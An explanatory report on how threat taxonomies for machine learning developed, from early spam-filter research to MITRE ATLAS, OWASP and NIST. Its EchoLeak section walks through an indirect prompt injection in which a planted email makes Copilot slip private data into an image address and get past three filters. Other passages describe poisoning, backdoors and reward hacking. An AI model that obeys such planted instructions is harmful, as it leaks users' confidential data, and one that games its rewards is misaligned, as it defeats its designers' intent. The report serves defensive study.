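# How threat taxonomies for machine learning were built and what they shape

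## What a threat taxonomy is and the attacks it sorts

A threat taxonomy sorts the ways someone can attack a system, or the system can fail, into categories. Security teams have used such taxonomies for ordinary software for decades. Three are widely used for machine learning. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATLAS. Contributors to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publish ranked "Top 10" lists of risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, publishes reports on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them.

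The simplest use of a taxonomy is to give people the same names for the same things. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of NIST's report, describes its aim as "establishing a common language" for the field. A taxonomy can also serve as a checklist. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, security teams use OWASP's entries to check the coverage of their threat models and their red teaming (testing a system by attacking it with permission). Labeling incidents also lets people compare and count them. MITRE (2023) collects attacks as case studies under ATLAS. One describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million.

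These uses have conflicting requirements. A checklist has to be short enough for a busy team to finish, while a vocabulary has to cover everything that specialists want to discuss. Counting incidents only works if two people would put the same incident in the same category.

### The basic attacks

Security people usually describe harm to a system by three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the system's behavior. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, ties eleven kinds of attack on AI to these properties. A handful of those attacks appear in every taxonomy.

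In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of altered stop signs that a vision system classifies as speed limit signs.

Poisoning means corrupting a model or its training data so that the model later misbehaves. For example, a spammer can poison a mail filter by slipping thousands of junk messages, labelled as legitimate, into its training data.

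In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, recording its answers and training a second model on the results. According to the ATLAS text that the threat-sharing project MISP reproduces, the attacker can also use the copy to prepare other attacks on the original.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, knowing that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

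Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE has separate entries for *Direct* and *Indirect* injection, defined by how the text reaches the model. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, for example someone who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and offer a refund. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model will read later, such as a web page, and the user may never see it.

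Even these definitions are not fully settled. OWASP's 2026 definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from a legitimate user or a malicious one. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry requires an adversary. The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) is also unclear. Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products, merged the two in its own taxonomy. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that five researchers asked to sort the hardest cases would probably give different answers. Cisco had little commercial reason to admit that its own categories did not work.

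The three organisations also differ on whether a threat needs an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without one, such as plain inaccuracy. OWASP's list includes "misinformation", which a model can produce on its own.

### The older tools

Each organisation built on its existing practices. MITRE's best-known product is ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave inside ordinary computer systems, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. Its two basic units are the tactic, an attacker's aim at one stage, and the technique, a method of achieving that aim. For example, "initial access" is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email to get in is a technique. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 222 techniques for company networks alone. MITRE added techniques that involve AI in its October *Updates*, so the division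 between ATT&CK and ATLAS is changing.

MITRE also started two public lists that the software industry uses. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers each publicly known flaw in a particular product. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) names the kinds of mistake that produce such flaws. One CWE entry, such as the one for writing past the end of allotted memory, can cover thousands of flaws with CVE numbers.

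OWASP's list for language models, first issued in 2023, follows the pattern of its Top 10 for web applications, a short list of the most serious risks for people who build websites, with entries such as "injection" and "broken access control". NIST contributed its practice of writing definitions and voluntary guidance that other standards then use. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report has no legal force.

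### Three ways to sort an attack

NIST sorts attacks from the attacker's point of view. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by:

- the type of system, either predictive (it labels or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images and the like);
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens;
- the attacker's goal;
- the attacker's capabilities and access;
- the attacker's knowledge of the system, which can run from full sight of the model's internals ("white-box") to none ("black-box").

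The index of codes, however, sorts attacks by type of system and then by the attacker's goal. Availability violations have the code NISTAML.01, integrity violations .02, privacy compromises .03, misuse .04 and supply chain attacks .05. "Privacy" here roughly means confidentiality.

A single method can serve several goals, so a taxonomy sorted by goal must list some methods more than once. Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears under availability, integrity and privacy, although its number belongs to the availability series. Model poisoning has three different codes. Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use, and they sort by technical method instead. Their criticism is fair when the taxonomy is used to look up attacks, but the extra dimensions are useful to a researcher who wants to state precisely what an attacker could see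 and do.

ATLAS follows the steps of an attack. MITRE reused the tactics and techniques of ATT&CK, and the ATLAS data file links the tactic of reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, lists the technique of prompt injection (AML.T0051) under the tactic "execution". MITRE's definition treats an injection as a possible foothold for whatever the attacker does next, as an analyst of ordinary break-ins would. MITRE draws its entries from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations, which leaves gaps. In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues listed five attacks that they could not find in ATLAS, including Rowhammer, which corrupts a model by disturbing the memory chips that hold it.

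OWASP ranks weaknesses in an application. According to SC Media, the first seven on the 2026 list are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits), and misinformation. The last three are hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. A developer with limited time can use the ranking to decide where to start, which neither of the other schemes allows. But Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the list gives little insight into what an attacker must be able to do. OWASP (2026) says that the 2026 edition maps its risks to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, and does not present the list as a rival to the other schemes.

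### EchoLeak under the three schemes

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's question by searching their mail and files, then passing what it finds to a language model. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit this design to attack a user with one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

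*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. The attacker sends the employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter, it retrieves the email along with the internal material. Following the hidden instructions, Copilot writes an answer with an image whose web address contains the private details. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker. Microsoft had a filter for malicious prompts, another for outside links and a rule against loading images from unknown sites. The attack got past all three, using a Microsoft Teams address that the image rule allowed to get past the last.

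Fortune (2025) reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

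The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list. Microsoft's description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, calls it "AI command injection", with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. This is useful to a customer who wants to know how bad the flaw was, but someone building a different assistant learns little from it.

NIST's 2025 scheme classifies EchoLeak as a privacy attack on a generative system already in use. The method is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). For the result, "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) fits best, because the data came from mail and files connected to Copilot, though "leaking information from user interactions" (NISTAML.036) is a plausible second label. NIST also asks what access the attacker had, and the answer is the most alarming fact in the case. The attacker had no account in the organisation and could not query Copilot,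 but needed only to send an email. The index has no entries for two parts of the attack that lie outside the model, an image that loads by itself and a trusted address that passes requests along. Without these, the attack would have needed a click or failed. The codes may soon change. NIST (2026) released a draft in November 2026 that centres on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them, with comments open until December 18.

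ATLAS and OWASP can both be read step by step. The OWASP column in the table below follows Reddy and Gujral's mapping, with their 2023 names updated to the 2026 names and ranks.

| Step | ATLAS technique | OWASP weakness (2026 rank) |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions reaches the mailbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Prompt injection (1) |
| Copilot reads the email while answering a question | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Excessive agency (3) |
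| Copilot takes private details and puts them in an image address | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | Sensitive information disclosure (2); improper output handling (10) |
| The employee's software loads the image and sends the details out | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Improper output handling (10); sensitive information disclosure (2) |

The ATLAS column presents the attack as a sequence of steps, so a defender can look for one to interrupt. It also separates the email's arrival from the moment when Copilot acts on it. In PromptRiskDB's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, the arrival comes under both "initial access" and "persistence", because a planted message can stay in a mailbox until a later question triggers it. A security team could search for such messages before anything leaks. But every entry describes something the attacker does,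 so the column leaves out the design decision that made the attack possible, which was to let strangers' emails and confidential files into the same answer.

OWASP's categories emphasize that decision. "Excessive agency" covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, and "improper output handling" covers software that trusts whatever the model writes. Both are faults a developer can fix. But the column doesn't show whether the attacker was an employee with a login or a stranger with an email address. The ranks can also mislead. Improper output handling comes last in the 2026 list, yet in EchoLeak it was the weakness that allowed a manipulated answer to leak data without the user clicking anything.

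EchoLeak also shows how hard it is to count incidents by category. The flaw fits four of OWASP's ten entries, but another analyst could reasonably choose fewer, since "agency" may seem too strong a word for Copilot answering a question. Reddy and Gujral filed the instruction that told Copilot not to mention the email under "overreliance", with insecure output handling as an alternative or addition. The 2026 list has no entry called overreliance, and the closest one, misinformation, is a poor fit for an answer that may have been accurate and only hid its source. A record that gives a code number without the year is also ambiguous, because LLM02 meant insecure output handling in 2023, but sensitive information disclosure is now second on the list.

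Willison argues that such leaks recur because systems combine access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. Each of these is a normal feature of a useful assistant. The three schemes have entries that touch on one or another of these features, but none has an entry for the combination, so a team that works through a checklist one entry at a time can miss it.

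## 2004 to 2018: researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows and wants

The first academic schemes for sorting attacks on machine learning grew out of efforts to filter spam. By the early 2000s, many email filters learned from examples which words suggested spam, and spammers responded by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones. Standard learning theory did not account for this because it assumed that the messages a filter received in use would resemble its training data, regardless of what the filter did.

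*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter scored each word by how strongly it suggested spam and blocked any message whose total exceeded a threshold. The spammer knew the scores and looked for the smallest changes that would bring a message under the threshold. In one test, each added word reduced the spammer's payoff by 1 unit and each delivered message increased it by 20, so the spammer would add at most 20 words. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The researchers then built a filter that estimated how likely each incoming message was to be a disguised version of some other spam message. That filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but it had to know the spammer's payoffs and methods. When the two sides took repeated turns, neither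 settled on a fixed strategy, because words that helped the spammer in one round became suspicious in the next, and useful again once the spammer had dropped them.

Real spammers rarely have a copy of the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind the filter and watches which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek simulated this with filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the best possible one. A spammer choosing from 1,000 common English words needed a median of about 10,000 test messages against one type of filter and 25,000 against another. The attack failed at the first step in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Even so, the experiment showed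 that an attacker could learn about a model by querying it, and later schemes treated knowledge as a matter of degree.

### Three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up a general scheme at the University of California, Berkeley. It places an attack on three axes:

- **Influence.** A *causative* attack alters the training process through the training data. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, for example by probing it.
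- **Security violation.** An *integrity* attack gets harmful input accepted. An *availability* attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack concerns one input or a small set of them. An *indiscriminate* attack succeeds with any input from a broad class.

"Integrity" has a narrower meaning here than in general security, where it covers any tampering. The 2006 paper used a network intrusion detector as its running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) filled the grid with attacks on a spam filter, and the table below draws on those examples.

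| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: wanted mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Send harmless messages that use the words of one planned advert in a different order, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam that contains the likely words of one expected message, so that the filter learns to block it |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Do the same for an advert with many versions, any of which will do | Send spam that contains a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to distrust ordinary words |
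| Exploratory, targeted | Reword one particular advert until it passes | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam run, which buries their inbox in bounced mail and complaints |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try many adverts and keep whichever passes | Do the same to anyone in an organisation |

The two exploratory availability attacks barely involve machine learning. Barreno and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that such attacks on a system's learning component are uncommon, and suspect that an attacker who cannot influence the training data has easier ways to cause disruption. The taxonomy still includes them because its grid has a category for every combination, whether or not anyone attacks that way.

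The grid also influenced what the Berkeley group studied. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (a title NIST later used), Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) write that known attacks by real spammers were mostly exploratory integrity attacks. But the group found causative attacks "more compelling", and built a causative availability attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter. This is early evidence that a taxonomy can steer research towards attacks that real attackers are not yet using.

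In experiments by Barreno and colleagues (2010), SpamBayes normally recognised 97% of legitimate mail, but only 66% after dictionary-filled messages made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000. The figure fell to 47% when the messages used a word list taken from online discussion groups. The researchers then tested a defence that discards any training message that makes the filter noticeably less accurate. It caught every dictionary message. But when the attacker knew every word of an expected email and targeted only that email, the defended filter still sent it to spam 66% of the time. A message that affects only one future email barely changes the result of a general accuracy test. The distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks therefore mattered to anyone choosing a defence.

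### Knowledge, privacy and the whole pipeline

Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, for attackers who use a model's responses to infer confidential information. They also distinguished attackers who control a few training examples completely, as a spammer does, from those who can alter all the data but only slightly, as someone adding traffic to a network does. Attackers may also differ in how much they know about the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the data. In one experiment on a network anomaly detector, an attacker who could see the traffic on just one link added enough to raise average volumes by 10% during training. The share of later attacks that the detector missed rose from about 4% to 28%.

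Researchers already found it difficult to choose how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic.

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended the scheme from the learning algorithm to the whole chain around it. In a self-driving car, that chain runs from the camera through image processing and the model to the brakes, and an attacker can interfere at any point. They sorted attacks by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and treated the model itself as something to keep confidential. Their scheme could therefore include model extraction, which has no obvious place in a grid designed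 around a filter's mistakes.

By this time a second group of researchers was studying attacks on neural networks that recognise images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviewed ten years of work by both groups and pointed out connections between the two. It uses the terms "poisoning" and "evasion", which are easier to remember than "causative" and "exploratory". NIST's taxonomy uses them too.

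### Evasion as an equation

The work on images began with a surprising result from Szegedy and colleagues. They took a picture that a good neural network classified correctly, changed its pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference, and got a wrong answer. Other researchers turned this into a mathematical problem, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, state in essentially this form:

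choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds δ, a list of changes with one entry for each number in x. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Researchers measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, in several ways, for example by the largest change to any single number, and ε is the limit on that size.

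Suppose a model computes the score 2a − 3b + c from three numbers and labels the input "malicious" if the score is above zero. A malicious input of (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) scores 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the model labels it correctly. If the attacker can change each number by at most ε = 0.1, the score falls most when they lower a, raise b and lower c by 0.1 each, so δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the model labels the input harmless. With a common loss function, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.74. If ε were 0.05, the score could fall only to 0.2 and the attack would fail.

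The example also shows why images are vulnerable. An image has many thousands of numbers, and a small change to each one lowers the score a little, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. The attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each number. In a neural network, the gradient shows this because it measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input. Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's internals.

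This definition made progress easy to measure. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but only 600 after an attacker has made the worst change within ε to each one, its accuracy under attack is 60%. Another team can try to beat that score using the same images and the same ε, without real attackers, human judges or a deployed product. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that followed essentially these rules. They also recall that the researchers who introduced the measure meant it as a toy problem, chosen because it would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems.

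The measure was less reliable than it looked because finding the worst δ for a neural network is computationally intractable in general. Researchers use approximate searches instead, and a weak search makes a defence look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Gilmer and colleagues put the total across three papers at 18 defences weaker than first reported. Still, the formal definition of security made those failures easier to prove than a vaguer one would have.

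### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues mainly objected that researchers had chosen which threats to study to fit a convenient equation. They looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers do not mind. Spammers design images from scratch. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, the example that NIST still uses for evasion, can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

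"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) proposed sorting attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted must make changes that nobody can detect. Others must preserve the content of a given input, produce something that looks unsuspicious, or deliver some payload such as working malware. The freest can submit anything. To show that the difference matters, the paper tested the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. Changing only the background around each digit left the digit perfectly readable but reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of how it worked.

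Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, disputed a different assumption, that the attacker does sophisticated mathematics. The group, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argued that real attackers use simple tactics against systems built on machine learning. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients. This is limited evidence, because a victim who finds a strange input usually cannot tell how someone made it. But the gap between research and practice was large. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers in six years, while almost 90% of organisations in a survey said they were not equipped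 to protect their models.

Defenders of the worst-case approach reply that security researchers should study attacks before anyone is harmed. Barreno and colleagues (2010) follow the common practice of overestimating the attacker when in doubt, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the standard measure and was one of Gilmer's co-authors, added a partial dissent to their paper. He argued that work on small changes is useful basic research that may later become relevant to security.

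Gradients may also matter less than the slogan suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes, but does not demonstrate, that an attacker could get similar results without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best. This method also requires the attacker to be able to test the model. Lowd and Meek's spammer could do so from an ordinary email account, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot normally query a network intrusion detector, and still judges gradient attacks impractical there.

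The worst-case argument is a better reply to Apruzzese and colleagues than to Gilmer and colleagues. It is cautious to assume that the attacker can see inside the model, but incautious to assume that the attacker will stay within ε, because that rules out cruder attacks that real people already use. A defence tested only under these standard assumptions can therefore guard against knowledge that attackers may lack and still fail against the cruder attacks.

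### An attacker outside the model

Both sides of this dispute assumed there was an attacker. Barreno and colleagues (2010) define a threat model as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. For Gilmer and colleagues, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it. In the equation, someone outside the model chooses δ to raise the loss, while the model is a fixed function with no aims of its own. If δ is zero and the answer is wrong, researchers count it as an ordinary error.

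These taxonomies can describe an outsider who corrupts a model, feeds it misleading inputs or steals from it, but they have no category for a model that takes a harmful action when nobody is attacking. That omission was reasonable for spam filters and image classifiers, which only label their inputs. Papernot and colleagues explicitly placed the implications of AI for safety in society outside their scope and referred readers to a separate review.

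## 2019 to 2023: Microsoft and MITRE build a catalogue for security analysts

Microsoft's first taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), listed deliberate attacks alongside failures that need no attacker. Papernot and colleagues had kept these two subjects apart. The group from Microsoft and Harvard published the list in November 2019, within two weeks of a draft taxonomy from NIST (2019) that had co-authors from MITRE. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on attacks in the previous two years, and Kumar and colleagues wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to have one set of names for what those papers described.

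They counted eleven kinds of attack and six unintended failures, in which a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The six are:

- reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to earn them without doing what its designers wanted;
- side effects, in which such a system does damage on the way to its goal, like a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box;
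- distributional shift, in which the system meets conditions that differ from those in testing (two systems that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed after researchers moved the lava slightly);
- natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that happen to fool the model;
- common corruption, such as fog, noise or a tilted image;
- incomplete testing in realistic conditions.

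For each attack, the list gives the security property it threatens, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker stays within those rules. For example, someone who copies a model by querying it sends the same kind of request as a paying customer. Lawyers therefore cannot assume existing computer-crime law covers these seven attacks, and ordinary access controls will not stop them.

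By Kumar and colleagues' own account, the taxonomy led Microsoft to change its development process so that engineers had a threat model to work through before releasing a machine-learning system, and security staff had a standard way to classify flaws. Outside the company, the US policy paper *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used both halves of the taxonomy, including reward hacking and side effects.

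### Interviews at 28 organisations

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, the first author of the 2019 list, also led interviews about how organisations protect their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 organisations with more than 1,000 employees and ten smaller ones. Cybersecurity companies were the largest group, followed by healthcare and government, and the rest ranged from banking to food processing. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, although sometimes one person did both jobs. None of the organisations were start-ups, and most were in the United States or Europe.

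All 28 organizations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named deceptive emails and malware as the main threat and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already been tested against such attacks.

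The researchers then went through a list of eleven attacks, which matches the 2019 taxonomy, and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks access rules? | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | No | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model through queries | No | 6 |
| Model inversion | Uses queries to recover private information the model learned from | No | 4 |
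| Backdoor | Supplies a model that misbehaves when it meets a secret trigger | Yes | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No | 3 |
| Perturbation (adversarial examples) | Alters an input to change the answer | No | 2 |
| Physical adversarial example | Makes an object that misleads the model, such as patterned glasses | No | 0 |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a different task | No | 0 |
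| Malicious provider | Uses a customer's model to recover the customer's data | Yes | 0 |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a model that others download | Yes | 0 |
| Software dependencies | Exploits an ordinary bug in code the system relies on | Yes | 0 |

The choices add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, although each could pick only one attack. Even with that discrepancy, poisoning clearly came first, while adversarial examples, the subject of so many research papers, were chosen only twice. The researchers suggest that poisoning ranked so high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 a group of users taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. A financial company told the interviewers that it worried about its own system making inappropriate recommendations in the same way.

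These answers are weak evidence about which attacks were happening, because they record what people feared after an interviewer from Microsoft had shown them a list. The finding that few practitioners knew the subject is better supported. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a separate study with 72 participants that also found low awareness.

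### From the interviews to an argument for a catalogue

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues proposed a searchable collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, which security analysts already used. If researchers registered each new attack there, analysts could see ordinary attacks and attacks on models in one place.

The main number in this argument is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for it. The figure in the introduction is 25 of 28 organisations lacking the right tools to secure their systems. In the results section it is 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The percentage hardly changes (89% or 88%), but the wording became stronger as others repeated it. Microsoft repeated that 25 organisations lacked the right tools when it launched the catalogue in October 2020, while the wording on the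 front page of MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* is that 25 "did not know how to secure their ML systems".

A forecast from the research firm Gartner changed more. Microsoft quoted Gartner as predicting that 30% of cyberattacks *on AI systems* through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Gartner's own phrase was "all AI cyberattacks". On its front page, MITRE dropped the qualification and applied the 30% to cyberattacks in general, a far larger and much less plausible claim. Eidson repeated the larger claim the next year in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, on MITRE's website.

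The partners did not entirely agree on how urgent the threat was. The analysts saw it as futuristic, which Microsoft called "cognitive dissonance", pointing to a rise in attacks over four years. In an interview MITRE published for the launch, its chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that people often overstate the risks of AI and that attackers do not typically go after AI first.

### The matrix of October 2020

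Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with eleven other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto. Nicolas Papernot, whose 2016 scheme had covered the whole chain around a model, contributed from Toronto. Microsoft did much of the work, and MITRE's early list of contributors has 20 names from Microsoft and four from MITRE.

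The matrix is a table with a column for each tactic. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) describes seven: reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence, defense evasion, exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. Each column lists techniques, with those that apply only to machine learning in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white. The initial access column, for example, lists phishing and the use of a valid account alongside a pre-trained model with a backdoor. The impact column includes ransomware as well as attacks that make a model give wrong answers.

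The team chose this mixture deliberately. When it studied attacks on working systems, it found that some attackers used only ordinary methods, some used only machine-learning methods and others combined them. The academic schemes of the previous decade mostly left out attackers who log in and take the model file. The matrix therefore partly addresses the complaint Apruzzese and colleagues later made about unrealistic attackers.

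The columns fitted some machine-learning attacks badly. Data poisoning was under defense evasion, which makes sense if the target is a malware detector, but less so if it is a chatbot like Tay. Evasion appeared twice, under defense evasion for cases where the attacker is hiding from a security product, and under impact for cases where the wrong answer is itself the harm.

The matrix includes most of the eleven attacks from 2019, though not reprogramming, and none of the six unintended failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) accurately described the matrix as codifying "the security failures" in AI systems. The name of one unintended failure, "common corruption", meant fog or noise that no attacker had caused in 2019, but the matrix uses it as an example of an evasion attack, which requires an adversary.

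Kumar, Nyström and colleagues had already limited the interviews to failures caused by a malicious attacker, explicitly excluding reward hacking, distributional shift and common corruption. This was reasonable for a tool aimed at security analysts, who look for intruders and usually have no say in how engineers design a reward. But as a result, the catalogue most closely connected to everyday security work started without half of Microsoft's own list of failures.

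### The first case studies

Seven case studies came with the matrix, and MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) describes each one:

- A researcher found that anyone could register for the private code store of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The store held login keys and gave access to 70,000 video samples.
- Two researchers built a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documents before OpenAI had released the full version.
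- Researchers got malicious emails past a filter made by the security company Proofpoint.
- Twitter users poisoned Tay.
- Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform.
- Microsoft's testers also fooled an image model in a new product.
- MITRE's testers fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern.

Only one of the seven cases, the attack on Tay, involved outsiders who meant to do damage. Three others were exercises by the two organisations that ran the project, and the page lists their source as "None", so nobody outside could check the details. The GPT-2 researchers did not break into anything or query OpenAI's model. According to the Clearview entry, the researcher used no machine-learning techniques. MITRE's draft of that entry from a week earlier described only the exposed files, while the released version adds that someone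 with access to the training data could have made the model misclassify.

MITRE and Microsoft picked the cases to show a range of attacks, attackers, systems and uses. That is a sensible way to illustrate a new table, but it means the collection doesn't show which attacks are common.

The catalogue had four more cases by early December 2020, and two of them look more like crime. McAfee reported that someone had uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware to a site where security companies share samples. Several companies' products then started to label the copies as ransomware, though most would not run. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, described attackers who bought stolen face photographs, turned them into videos with blinking eyes, and fed those videos to a face recognition system through a fake camera app. The other two cases were research projects, one on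 translation services and one on Cylance, a malware detector.

### The relaunch as ATLAS

MITRE released a second version under a new name, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The security company HiddenLayer dates the release to June 2021. MITRE's Christina Liaghati told Eidson that the matrix needed "a stronger name" to get more of the community to adopt it. McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Citadel AI were among the newer contributors. The new website linked each case study to the techniques it involved.

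The catalogue also gained two tactics with no counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, dates both to May 2021. "AI Model Access" covers how an attacker reaches the model, such as through a public service, a product that uses the model, or the physical place where a camera collects the model's data. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model, poisoning the target or crafting misleading inputs.

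The Proofpoint case shows why these tactics were needed. Proofpoint's system gave each email a set of scores and wrote them into the header, the block of technical lines that most readers never see. Two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, used those scores to work out how to beat the system. Their steps fit the ATLAS tactics like this:

| Step | ATLAS tactic | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
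| Learn that the headers contain the model's scores | Discovery | Stop putting the scores where outsiders can read them |
| Collect emails together with the scores that the live system gave them | AI Model Access | Watch for senders who seem to be testing the filter |
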